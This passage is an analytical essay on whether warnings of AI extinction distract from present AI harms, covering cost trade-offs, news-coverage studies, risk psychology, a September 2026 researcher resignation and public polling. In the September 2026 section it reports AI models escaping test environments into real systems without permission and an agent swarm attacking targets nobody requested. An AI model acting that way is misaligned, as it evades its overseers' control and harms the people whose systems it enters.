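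A critic could answer that ChatGPT started the boom but isn't all that has kept it going. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) both treat the warnings as advertising. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction helps companies recruit, because it makes the work sound important. Some of the worry also came before the boom, since people who feared dangerous AI helped found OpenAI, which made ChatGPT.

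The warnings plausibly brought in money, but nobody here has measured how much. Even if it was a lot, it might not have distracted people from present harm. More investment means more AI and probably more present harm, but people could be working on that harm just as hard as before.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute technology executives' prominence to their existing wealth and power. They also note that academics, politicians and civil-society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down. But the comparison with tobacco may help the critic. A tobacco executive had little to gain from announcing that cigarettes kill, whereas an AI executive who warns that the technology could kill everyone, and that few people understand it, gives governments a reason to ask for the executive's advice.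 Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that executives who give such warnings are telling regulators to be terrified and to trust only the companies to help them. So executives may get a hearing because of their money, but their warnings still affect what everyone talks about.

Swoboda and colleagues see limited evidence that companies steer debate towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. That year, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. They add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid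 regulation.

Neither example is very strong. Google was fixing an embarrassing fault that customers could see, and a company can do that and still prefer to discuss superintelligence rather than copyright or low pay. A company that warns about AI in general but discourages its staff from reporting specific problems is behaving much as the critics would expect.

The evidence about politicians is better. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that leaders were not neglecting present harms.

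A critic might say that two politicians are a small sample, and that the useful comparison is with what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Richards and colleagues raise another objection that doesn't depend on the number of laws: rules designed for superintelligence may suit present problems badly. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. These remedies would conflict even if legislators had unlimited time.

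Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which seems right on the evidence they discuss. But they often reject a critic's causal explanation because a simpler one exists, without testing either. Their Premise 1 also requires all four effects to be real, although one large effect would be enough for the critic's argument.

Their main objection to premise 2 is that one cause can gain attention and resources without another losing them. A danger as large as extinction may lead people to think about many ways that AI could go wrong. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, on some views of present risk, developers should work to remove bias and abuse from training data, while on some views of existential risk that work achieves little.

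### When does one cause really take from another?

A critic can argue directly from scarcity without the four effects, as Richards and colleagues do. Governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention tends to concentrate in one place. AlgorithmWatch likewise complains about the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets when highly capable models already need urgent governance.

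Scarcity alone is not enough, though. Whatever the two causes are, "X distracts from Y" is a good objection to X only when three conditions hold:

- There is a limited pool of something useful, such as money, parliamentary time or skilled people.
- X and Y draw on the same pool, so that what X gains comes out of what Y would have had.
- What Y loses would have done more good than what X does with it.

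Suppose a foundation spends an extra $2 million on research into preventing extinction. Suppose also that each dollar of that research prevents $1.50 of expected harm, while each dollar spent on checking hiring software for discrimination prevents $2.50. If the whole $2 million comes from the hiring checks, the foundation gives up $5 million of protection to get $3 million, so the critic is right, and the distraction causes a net loss of $2 million in protection.

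Now suppose that only $500,000 comes from the hiring checks and the rest comes from the foundation's budget for concert halls. The checks lose $1.25 million of protection and the research still provides $3 million. Music lovers have reason to complain, but the change reduces the total harm from AI. Finally, suppose that all the money comes from the hiring checks but the two rates of return are swapped. The foundation then gives up $3 million of protection and gets $5 million, so the change is an improvement even though the hiring checks lose as much money as in the first case.

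Richards and colleagues make a good case that resources are limited, but a less convincing one that extinction risk and current AI problems compete for the same resources. They write that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention from current AI problems, but the attention extinction gets could come from elsewhere. They also expect it to come from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, and the more that comes from those, the less has to come from current AI problems.

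Whether two causes compete for the same limited resource depends on the resource and the period. A technology reporter with one article to write today has to choose between them, but an editor who sees that readers want stories about AI can assign more reporters next month. The question needs evidence for each resource, because the answers may differ. For example, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that reading about extinction does not reduce worry about immediate harms, but they provide little evidence about grants or laws.

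The comparison of value causes the most trouble because it depends on how likely and how bad each danger is, and on what people can do about it. Critics and their opponents disagree about these points. Ball's headline calls the extinction scenarios "fantasies". If they are, time spent on them is wasted, and almost any other use of it would be better. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will not accept that description, and calling the risk a distraction gives them no reason to change their estimate. Bristow and colleagues think that disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control is behind many of the later disputes, including the one over how far resources are zero-sum.

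The argument mostly persuades people who already agree with its ranking of the dangers, but it can still be useful to them. For example, a funder who thinks present harms deserve more money may not have noticed how much of the budget has moved elsewhere.

### The mirror image

People worried about extinction sometimes make the same complaint in reverse. According to Bristow and colleagues, these people fear that dealing only with algorithmic harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

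The first two conditions apply in both directions. If deepfakes and superintelligence compete for the same parliamentary time, an hour spent on either leaves an hour less for the other. A critic who says they compete has to accept that present harms could be the distraction. Anyone who says there is room for both, as many people worried about extinction do, should not call it a distraction when a politician talks about jobs.

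Newsom's veto is weaker evidence than it appears for the reverse argument, that concern about present harms distracts from catastrophic risk. The vetoed bill was about catastrophic risk, and one of his objections was that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. But he could have signed it along with the deepfake bills, since signing those used up nothing that it needed. He also said that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. If something displaced the bill, it was probably concern for the AI industry rather than concern about deepfakes.

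The distraction argument would be stronger for a team of engineers who could either make a model harder to misuse for fraud or study whether it hides its intentions, because their hours are limited and they are qualified for both jobs. Most people who work on present harms don't have that choice. A sociologist who studies welfare software can't easily switch to working on how to control superintelligence, so persuading the sociologist to stop may add nothing to the effort to prevent extinction.

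The deck-chair comparison also assumes what the speaker needs to show. Moving deck chairs is pointless even on a ship that isn't sinking, but preventing fraud or discrimination helps people whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If one is coming, it matters whether the people doing this work could be helping to prevent it instead.

### Does a small chance of extinction deserve attention anyway?

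Price's principle of "big bang, low bar" is a reply to critics who think extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. It holds that a small chance of a very large loss is enough to deserve attention. The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

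NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks that people who dismiss extinction from AI are repeating the managers' mistake, with eight billion lives at stake instead of seven. Price partly acknowledges the analogy's limits. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that could cause extinction, and leading AI scientists disagree about the danger.

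Price also uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that the burden of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms investigate many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so serious. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Since wrongly ignoring the danger from AI could be the worst mistake of all, Price concludes that people who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it. In a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil call it highly contested whether AI could escape human control. That disagreement is enough for Price's argument, because it means experts haven't ruled the danger out.

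Richards and colleagues compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so one unlikely disaster would outrank everything else. They say we don't set priorities this way. A large asteroid could wipe us out, but people spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely. Richards and colleagues also argue that if AI researchers really accepted the wager, they would want to stop all AI research now.

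The objection works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but Price doesn't need to treat it that way. Eight billion deaths is a finite number, so the probability still matters. At Price's limit of one in ten million, the expected toll is 800 deaths, which would justify some research but not much more. At 10%, the lower end of Hinton's range, it is 800 million, which would justify a great deal. Not everyone finds it absurd to conclude that we should stop, either. Soares wants to end the race to superintelligence for roughly this reason.

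Price has therefore shown that a low probability is not by itself a reason to ignore extinction, but has not shown how much effort extinction should get. An emergency room can test everyone with chest pain without giving those patients all of its beds. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, and recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions about technology now can limit the choices available later.

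How much evidence a warning needs also depends on what people will do in response. If a warning leads to a few more research grants, a false alarm does little harm, much like an unnecessary heart test. If it leads to a law that keeps powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, a false alarm could do lasting damage, and a criminal court's standard of proof seems more suitable. A critic could accept Price's principle for research and still oppose applying it to drastic laws.

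### Is it really about status?

Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the distraction argument is not about resources, because people seldom make it about other pairs of related causes. Hardly anyone tells campaigners against drunk driving that they distract from speeding, although both problems compete for police time. News about one may even help the other by making readers more interested in road safety.

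Their explanation is that different people lead the two AI campaigns and don't much like each other. When a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that the people who warned about it were right. Those people gain credibility on other questions, including any view they hold that present harms matter less. The critics who called the warnings nonsense lose credibility, and so do the causes they are known for. If this is correct, people should accuse their rivals of causing a distraction much more often than they accuse their allies. That seems to fit, since supporters of public housing might well call tax breaks for home buyers a distraction, but probably wouldn't say the same of rent subsidies.

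I doubt this explains everything. Suppose journalists keep asking a doctor whether phone masts are spreading a virus. The doctor may well call the masts a distraction, and would be right, because the interview is short and the masts have nothing to do with the illness. Critics who think the risk of extinction from AI is equally unreal can call it a distraction for the same reason, without any thought of their own standing. They might be wrong, but their mistake would be about the danger itself.

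Status also affects who gets resources. Bristow and colleagues describe complaints that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students, getting sympathisers into influential jobs and shaping how governments respond. Advisory committees have a limited number of places, so two camps that want them have to compete. When a quarrel over status is about these places, the useful question is who should advise the government, and the answer depends little on how many dangers the public can worry about.

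People who make the status argument concede that choosing among causes involves trade-offs. A donor can't give the same $100 to two charities, and anyone who wants to do as much good as possible has to compare them. Proponents of the argument think few people who say "distraction" have made that comparison. That may well be true, but it also applies to many people who say "deck chairs". Proponents also think extinction risk would come at or near the top if people who say "distraction" did compare causes, but that depends on the disputed probabilities.

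### The fallacy of "there are worse problems"

The distraction argument resembles a bad argument often called the fallacy of relative privation, in which someone dismisses a problem because a worse one exists. A parent makes this mistake by telling a child not to complain about a toothache because other children are starving. The starving children are worse off, but the child still needs a dentist, and ignoring the toothache doesn't help the others.

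*Nature*'s headline told readers to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today". If we read it by itself, it commits the same fallacy, because present risks are no reason for silence about future ones. The editorial underneath makes a better argument, that doomsday talk encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Those claims may be wrong, but they describe how talking about one risk could harm work on the other. People worried about extinction also commit the fallacy when they dismiss discrimination because it will not kill everyone.

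A good distraction argument differs from the fallacy because the two risks draw on the same limited resources. A nurse alone on a night shift can accept that a sprained wrist hurts and still leave that patient to treat one with a heart attack, because there is only one nurse and the wrist can wait.

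## Which AI dangers win the news, and why?

People who call extinction a distraction often mean that news stories about the end of humanity take up space that should go to discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. This is partly a claim about how much coverage each risk gets, and researchers have measured some of that coverage.

### What journalists covered from 2022 to 2024

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a global database of online news, for 41 keywords about AI and found about 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets that a rating website had assessed for political leaning. About three-quarters of the downloads then failed because of paywalls or missing pages, which left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

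GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, picked out the articles that described some effect of AI on people or society and summarised every negative effect in them. This gave 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

The table gives the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of harm. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article could mention several.

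| Kind of harm | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Economic harm such as lost jobs (25.3%); deception and manipulation, especially in politics (18.5%) |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | Loss of privacy (13.6%); discrimination (13.0%) |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Damage to mental health; relying too much on AI |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images; sexual deepfakes; help with building weapons |
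| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction; loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use; mining for chip materials |

Until late 2024, extinction was a minor subject in AI news. Economic harm alone appeared in about three and a half times as many articles, even though the period includes the spring of 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both made headlines. Judging by total volume, extinction was probably not crowding other AI dangers out of the news.

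They could still have been right about prominence. The tally counts an article about a bank's new chatbot that mentions job losses in its last paragraph the same as a front-page story about the end of the world. A 34-month average also hides any few weeks when one subject dominated the news.

The model also made mistakes, putting about 15% of the hand-sorted summaries into a category that was plainly wrong. The researchers therefore reported only the six of their twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases it should have. They dropped the category on power, so the count doesn't show how often journalists wrote about AI concentrating power in a few hands. The sample also leaves out Latin America and everything not in English.

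Existential risk had its largest share, 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and mentioned environmental damage less often (0.7% against 2.4%). But societal harm came first in every region, with legal harm second. Allaham and colleagues think journalists prefer tangible harms that are already happening. They also suspect that outlets resemble one another because they share ideas about what is newsworthy and technology companies influence coverage.

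### Why some dangers break through

Research on social problems, risk perception and journalism suggests four reasons why some dangers lead the evening news while others can get steady coverage for years without ever doing so.

One reason some AI dangers get more news coverage than others is that public attention is limited. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described problems competing for places in "public arenas" such as newspapers, parliaments, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A front page holds a few stories, a committee can hold a few hearings, and people can worry about only so much. Far more situations could count as problems than will fit, so seriousness alone doesn't decide which get in. Drama, novelty and a fit with what powerful people already care about all help. A problem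 can also lose its place when audiences tire of it, unless someone finds a new way to dramatise it.

Hilgartner and Bosk thought that problems compete for attention at two levels. AI competes with war and inflation for space in the news, and different accounts of what is wrong with AI compete for the space it gets. An interview about extinction therefore competes with a report on unfair hiring software, at least until editors give AI more space.

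Dread gives some dangers an advantage. Psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. The ratings fell into two main groups. "Dread" covered hazards that people thought uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt. "Unknown" covered hazards that seemed new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

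Nuclear power scored high on both. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th. Of the two factors, dread was a much better predictor of how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to control it.

Unfamiliarity affects how people interpret accidents. A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, yet it turned people against nuclear power and cost the industry enormously, because they took it as a sign that worse could follow.

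Extinction by AI has nearly every quality on the dread list. Biased hiring software may be invisible and unfair, but nobody thinks it could kill everyone. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of a signal, because people were alarmed less by the damage to one company than by what more capable agents might do next time.

Slovic did not regard laypeople's fears as merely mistakes. Yearly death counts don't show whether a hazard could kill a whole population at once, and it is reasonable to care about that.

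Repetition can also make a danger seem more likely. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how this effect can reinforce itself. A few people voice a fear, others who hear it find the danger easier to imagine, some of them repeat it, and journalists report that concern is growing. People who know little about the subject take other people's belief as evidence, and people with doubts may keep quiet because they want approval. Activists can start or speed up the process on purpose.

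In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues give an example of an AI danger unrelated to extinction. Google searches for "AI suicide" peaked when journalists reported on three people whose deaths they linked to chatbots: a Belgian man in April 2023, a 14-year-old Floridian in October 2024 and a 16-year-old Californian in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until the third case, when they rose. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that such vivid coverage leads people to think these deaths are more common than they may be.

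A fear that spreads through a cascade may still be true, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a danger that officials had neglected. The same social pressure can also discourage people from voicing a fear. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction thought something like this was happening.

The last reason is that journalists give weight to insiders. They usually can't test a claim about what an AI system will do in five years, so they look at who is making it. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) that about a third of the sources in British news articles on AI came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Insiders who leave a company to speak freely, as Hinton did in 2023, are even more newsworthy because they seem to have both inside knowledge and independence.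 A person whom hiring software has wrongly rejected may never find out, and so may never contact a reporter.

An insider who trained models at a company is an excellent witness to how fast the company is moving and what its staff believe. Working there helps much less in judging whether those models could one day defeat everybody's efforts to stop them, because that depends on the whole world.

### September 2026

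In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered real computer systems without permission. The two disclosures came roughly a week apart and caused alarm, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

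Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied within hours that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Two headlines repeated that number without its qualifications. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, explains that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about future systems without proper safeguards, but the headline mentions neither point. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits both points and the ten-year timeframe.

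Other insiders then posted their views, several of which Constantin (2026) collected in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior AI developers were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

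Television and radio audiences heard about it at once. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"*, Coxon said that the development of AI didn't look very different from the film *Terminator*. On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) introduced its interview with him by reporting that OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

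Asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. So he still offered an AI danger to worry about, but a different one.

Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) calls the essay a real reversal. Amodei had thought the 2023 call for a pause was premature because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He changed his mind because AI systems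 were now helping to build their successors across the industry, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei responded to that incident much as the public responded to Three Mile Island. He asked what a more capable swarm with the same faults would do. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlighted his warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

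Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, wrote on 14 September that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. A day later, Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed another outlet's report that the administration had quietly split over whether to restrain AI, while Trump called the extinction warnings a "hoax". The story was still in the news on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay disclosing a delay in training and proposing guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

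### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

Coxon said little that was new. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, compares his thread with the one Jan Leike wrote when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. By 13 September, Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times Leike's total, which would be about six million.

The comparison suggests that insider authority isn't the whole explanation. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, while Coxon was a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for about four months. If seniority decided how far a warning spreads, Leike's should have spread further than Coxon's.

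Events in between are a better explanation. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics dried the ground, and Coxon happened to strike the next match. Lambert adds that fear sells because it is the simplest story. His explanation fits Slovic's account, in which an accident makes a dreaded technology look worse than the damage alone would suggest. But Lambert is explaining a single case after the fact, and nobody can test what would have happened that week without the incident. X may also have shown Coxon's posts to more people for unrelated reasons.

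There was probably also a cascade, but it affected insiders and everyone else differently. Hubinger said that Anthropic's staff already believed AI could kill all humans, so the resignation seems to have spread the willingness to say so more than the belief itself. To a viewer who had never thought about the subject, several experts agreeing in one week looked like several new pieces of evidence. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because many of them worked at the same two companies and had probably discussed the question with one another for years.

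Coxon also faced the familiar suspicion that such warnings are advertising, and denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving, and Coxon told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He would have kept the shares if he had stayed another two months. Giving them up is a good answer to the suspicion that he wanted to make money from Anthropic's coming share sale, though it doesn't rule out other motives.

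It is harder to say how much of the news the episode took up. A view on X means only that the site displayed a post to someone, who may have scrolled past it, and view counts don't show which stories editors dropped. The articles that Allaham and colleagues studied end in October 2024, nearly two years before the episode. To find out whether extinction displaced other harms, researchers would need to classify articles from before and after 8 September in the same way and measure AI stories as a share of all news. If AI coverage grew enough, discrimination and job losses could have had more articles than before even as their share of that coverage fell.

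### The rebuttals

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, addressed his rebuttal to the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper. He was criticising broadcasters as much as Coxon.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic with claims from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. His main objection was that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has encouraged this assumption for years by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He also quotes Emily Bender, who regretted "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

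This is a fair criticism of the interviews. When Hinton endorsed a figure above 10%, it would have been more useful to ask what the figure was based on than to say "Oh my god." The criticism is less convincing as a reason to ignore the warnings. Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. But if the probability is above 10%, better framing will not make anyone safer, and if it is close to zero, critics should show that.

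The Washington Free Beacon's conservative editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country after he and his counterparts at other AI companies asked for a slower pace. In the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that media coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

The rebuttals were themselves articles about extinction, so an editor who printed one had less room for a report on faulty welfare software. Critics who want journalists to cover present harms can encourage that more directly by giving them a story about such a harm.

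### Winning the news and moving people

Eleven months before Coxon resigned, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the message test in which jobs and children ranked first and extinction ranked last. They work for organisations that want the public to demand rules for AI, and they were looking for messages to persuade people to do so.

Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people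 from rating everything as very important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, whatever the wording, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

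According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so a theme can come last and still move people. If a message about extinction made someone fairly keen to sign a petition and every message about jobs made them slightly keener, extinction would lose every time. The test also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what anyone could say about it. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one odd line about an AI therapist, and without that line the theme's average rose to zero, meaning neither compelling nor uncompelling. No one in the test had to sign a petition, either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, because they thought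 it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

Still, the result is hard to square with 169 million views, and several differences between news and mobilisation could account for it.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these habits apply to AI. Their own results suggest that avoiding reminders of death is not the full explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale and did better than messages about inequality. The lack of personal connection seems the most plausible explanation, since most people have had a job or know a child but nobody has lived through an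 extinction.

A news story can succeed by astonishing people, even if they don't think it concerns them, and watching an interview takes little effort. But to write to a representative, people need to think that the issue concerns them and that a letter might help. Someone who believes that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, and that the companies and the president are determined to build it, may well be terrified and do nothing.

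The test also left out most of what made September unusual. Respondents read bare sentences, with no resigning researcher, no Nobel laureate on television and no recent incident. If extinction gets into the news because of novelty and insider authority, a test without them will underrate it. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, changed public opinion even though its subject was as terrible as extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the exception by the pictures of Hiroshima that every viewer knew and by living memories of bombed cities. AI had no such pictures in October 2025. The Hugging Face incident was far less severe than Hiroshima, but it has given people a real event to think about.

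News can also change policy without mobilising the public. Hilgartner and Bosk stressed that the arenas are connected, because officials follow the news and journalists follow officials. Senator Sanders said on 9 September, one day after Coxon's posts, that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei's essay appeared three days later, and neither man waited for petitions. Warnings about extinction may therefore reach politicians and executives quickly but recruit few members to a movement.

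Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that quick reactions don't last. They argue that when few voters rank an issue as a top priority, lobbyists and officials decide it among themselves, and that the technology lobby is strong. Their search data partly support this. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit that November barely affected them. Neither event led many people to search for "AI regulation". But the researchers admit that search counts are a rough measure of interest, and their data end a year before Coxon's resignation. Polls taken since then are a better guide to what the public now believes. Testing the same 18 messages on a new sample could show what would make people act.

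## Which AI risks do the public and researchers put first?

The answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's pollsters found that about three-quarters of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When the same pollsters asked people to choose, a majority were more afraid of people using AI than of AI acting alone. A few months earlier, another poll had found that only 6% of voters put AI of any kind among their two most important issues. These results are consistent, because someone can worry about extinction, worry more about criminals using AI, and still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

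### Rating one danger at a time

The simplest poll questions ask people how worried they are about a single danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% had little or no concern. The wording is mild, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still answer "somewhat concerned".

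Journalists can also choose which poll answers count as worry. The firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 46% saw a substantial or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. Sputnik counted everyone who saw any risk and got 78%. The Urdu headline of Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026) left out those who saw a small risk and gave 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded up to about two-thirds.

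Other pollsters ask whether people agree with a statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about making extinction risk from AI a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Neither result shows that people put extinction first, because the sentence places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people can agree with it without giving anything up.

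Ratings are more useful when a pollster asks about several dangers in the same way. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. For technology's effect on misinformation, the figure was 84%, compared with 83% for privacy, 79% for children's development and 76% for government surveillance. That question was about technology in general, but YouGov (2025) also found less concern about extinction when it asked 1,112 adult citizens about AI from 27 to 30 June 2025. In that poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 16% about AI ending the human race.

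Many people worry about extinction, but more worry about other dangers. The ratings don't clearly rank the top dangers, though, and the gap between 84% for misinformation and 83% for privacy is too small to show that the public puts misinformation ahead.

### Making people choose

Quinnipiac used a forced-choice question, which makes people pick one option instead of rating each. When asked which concerned them more, 52% said AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. 2% volunteered neither as their answer, and 12% gave no opinion.

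This is good evidence that more Americans fear misuse than loss of control, but not that they put misuse ahead of extinction, because people could also use AI to cause extinction. If 73% were concerned about survival and 52% feared human users more, at least 25% of all adults must have given both answers. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option over the other.

The number of options also affects answers about remedies. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some people who support a pause in a two-way question would probably choose something milder if it were offered.

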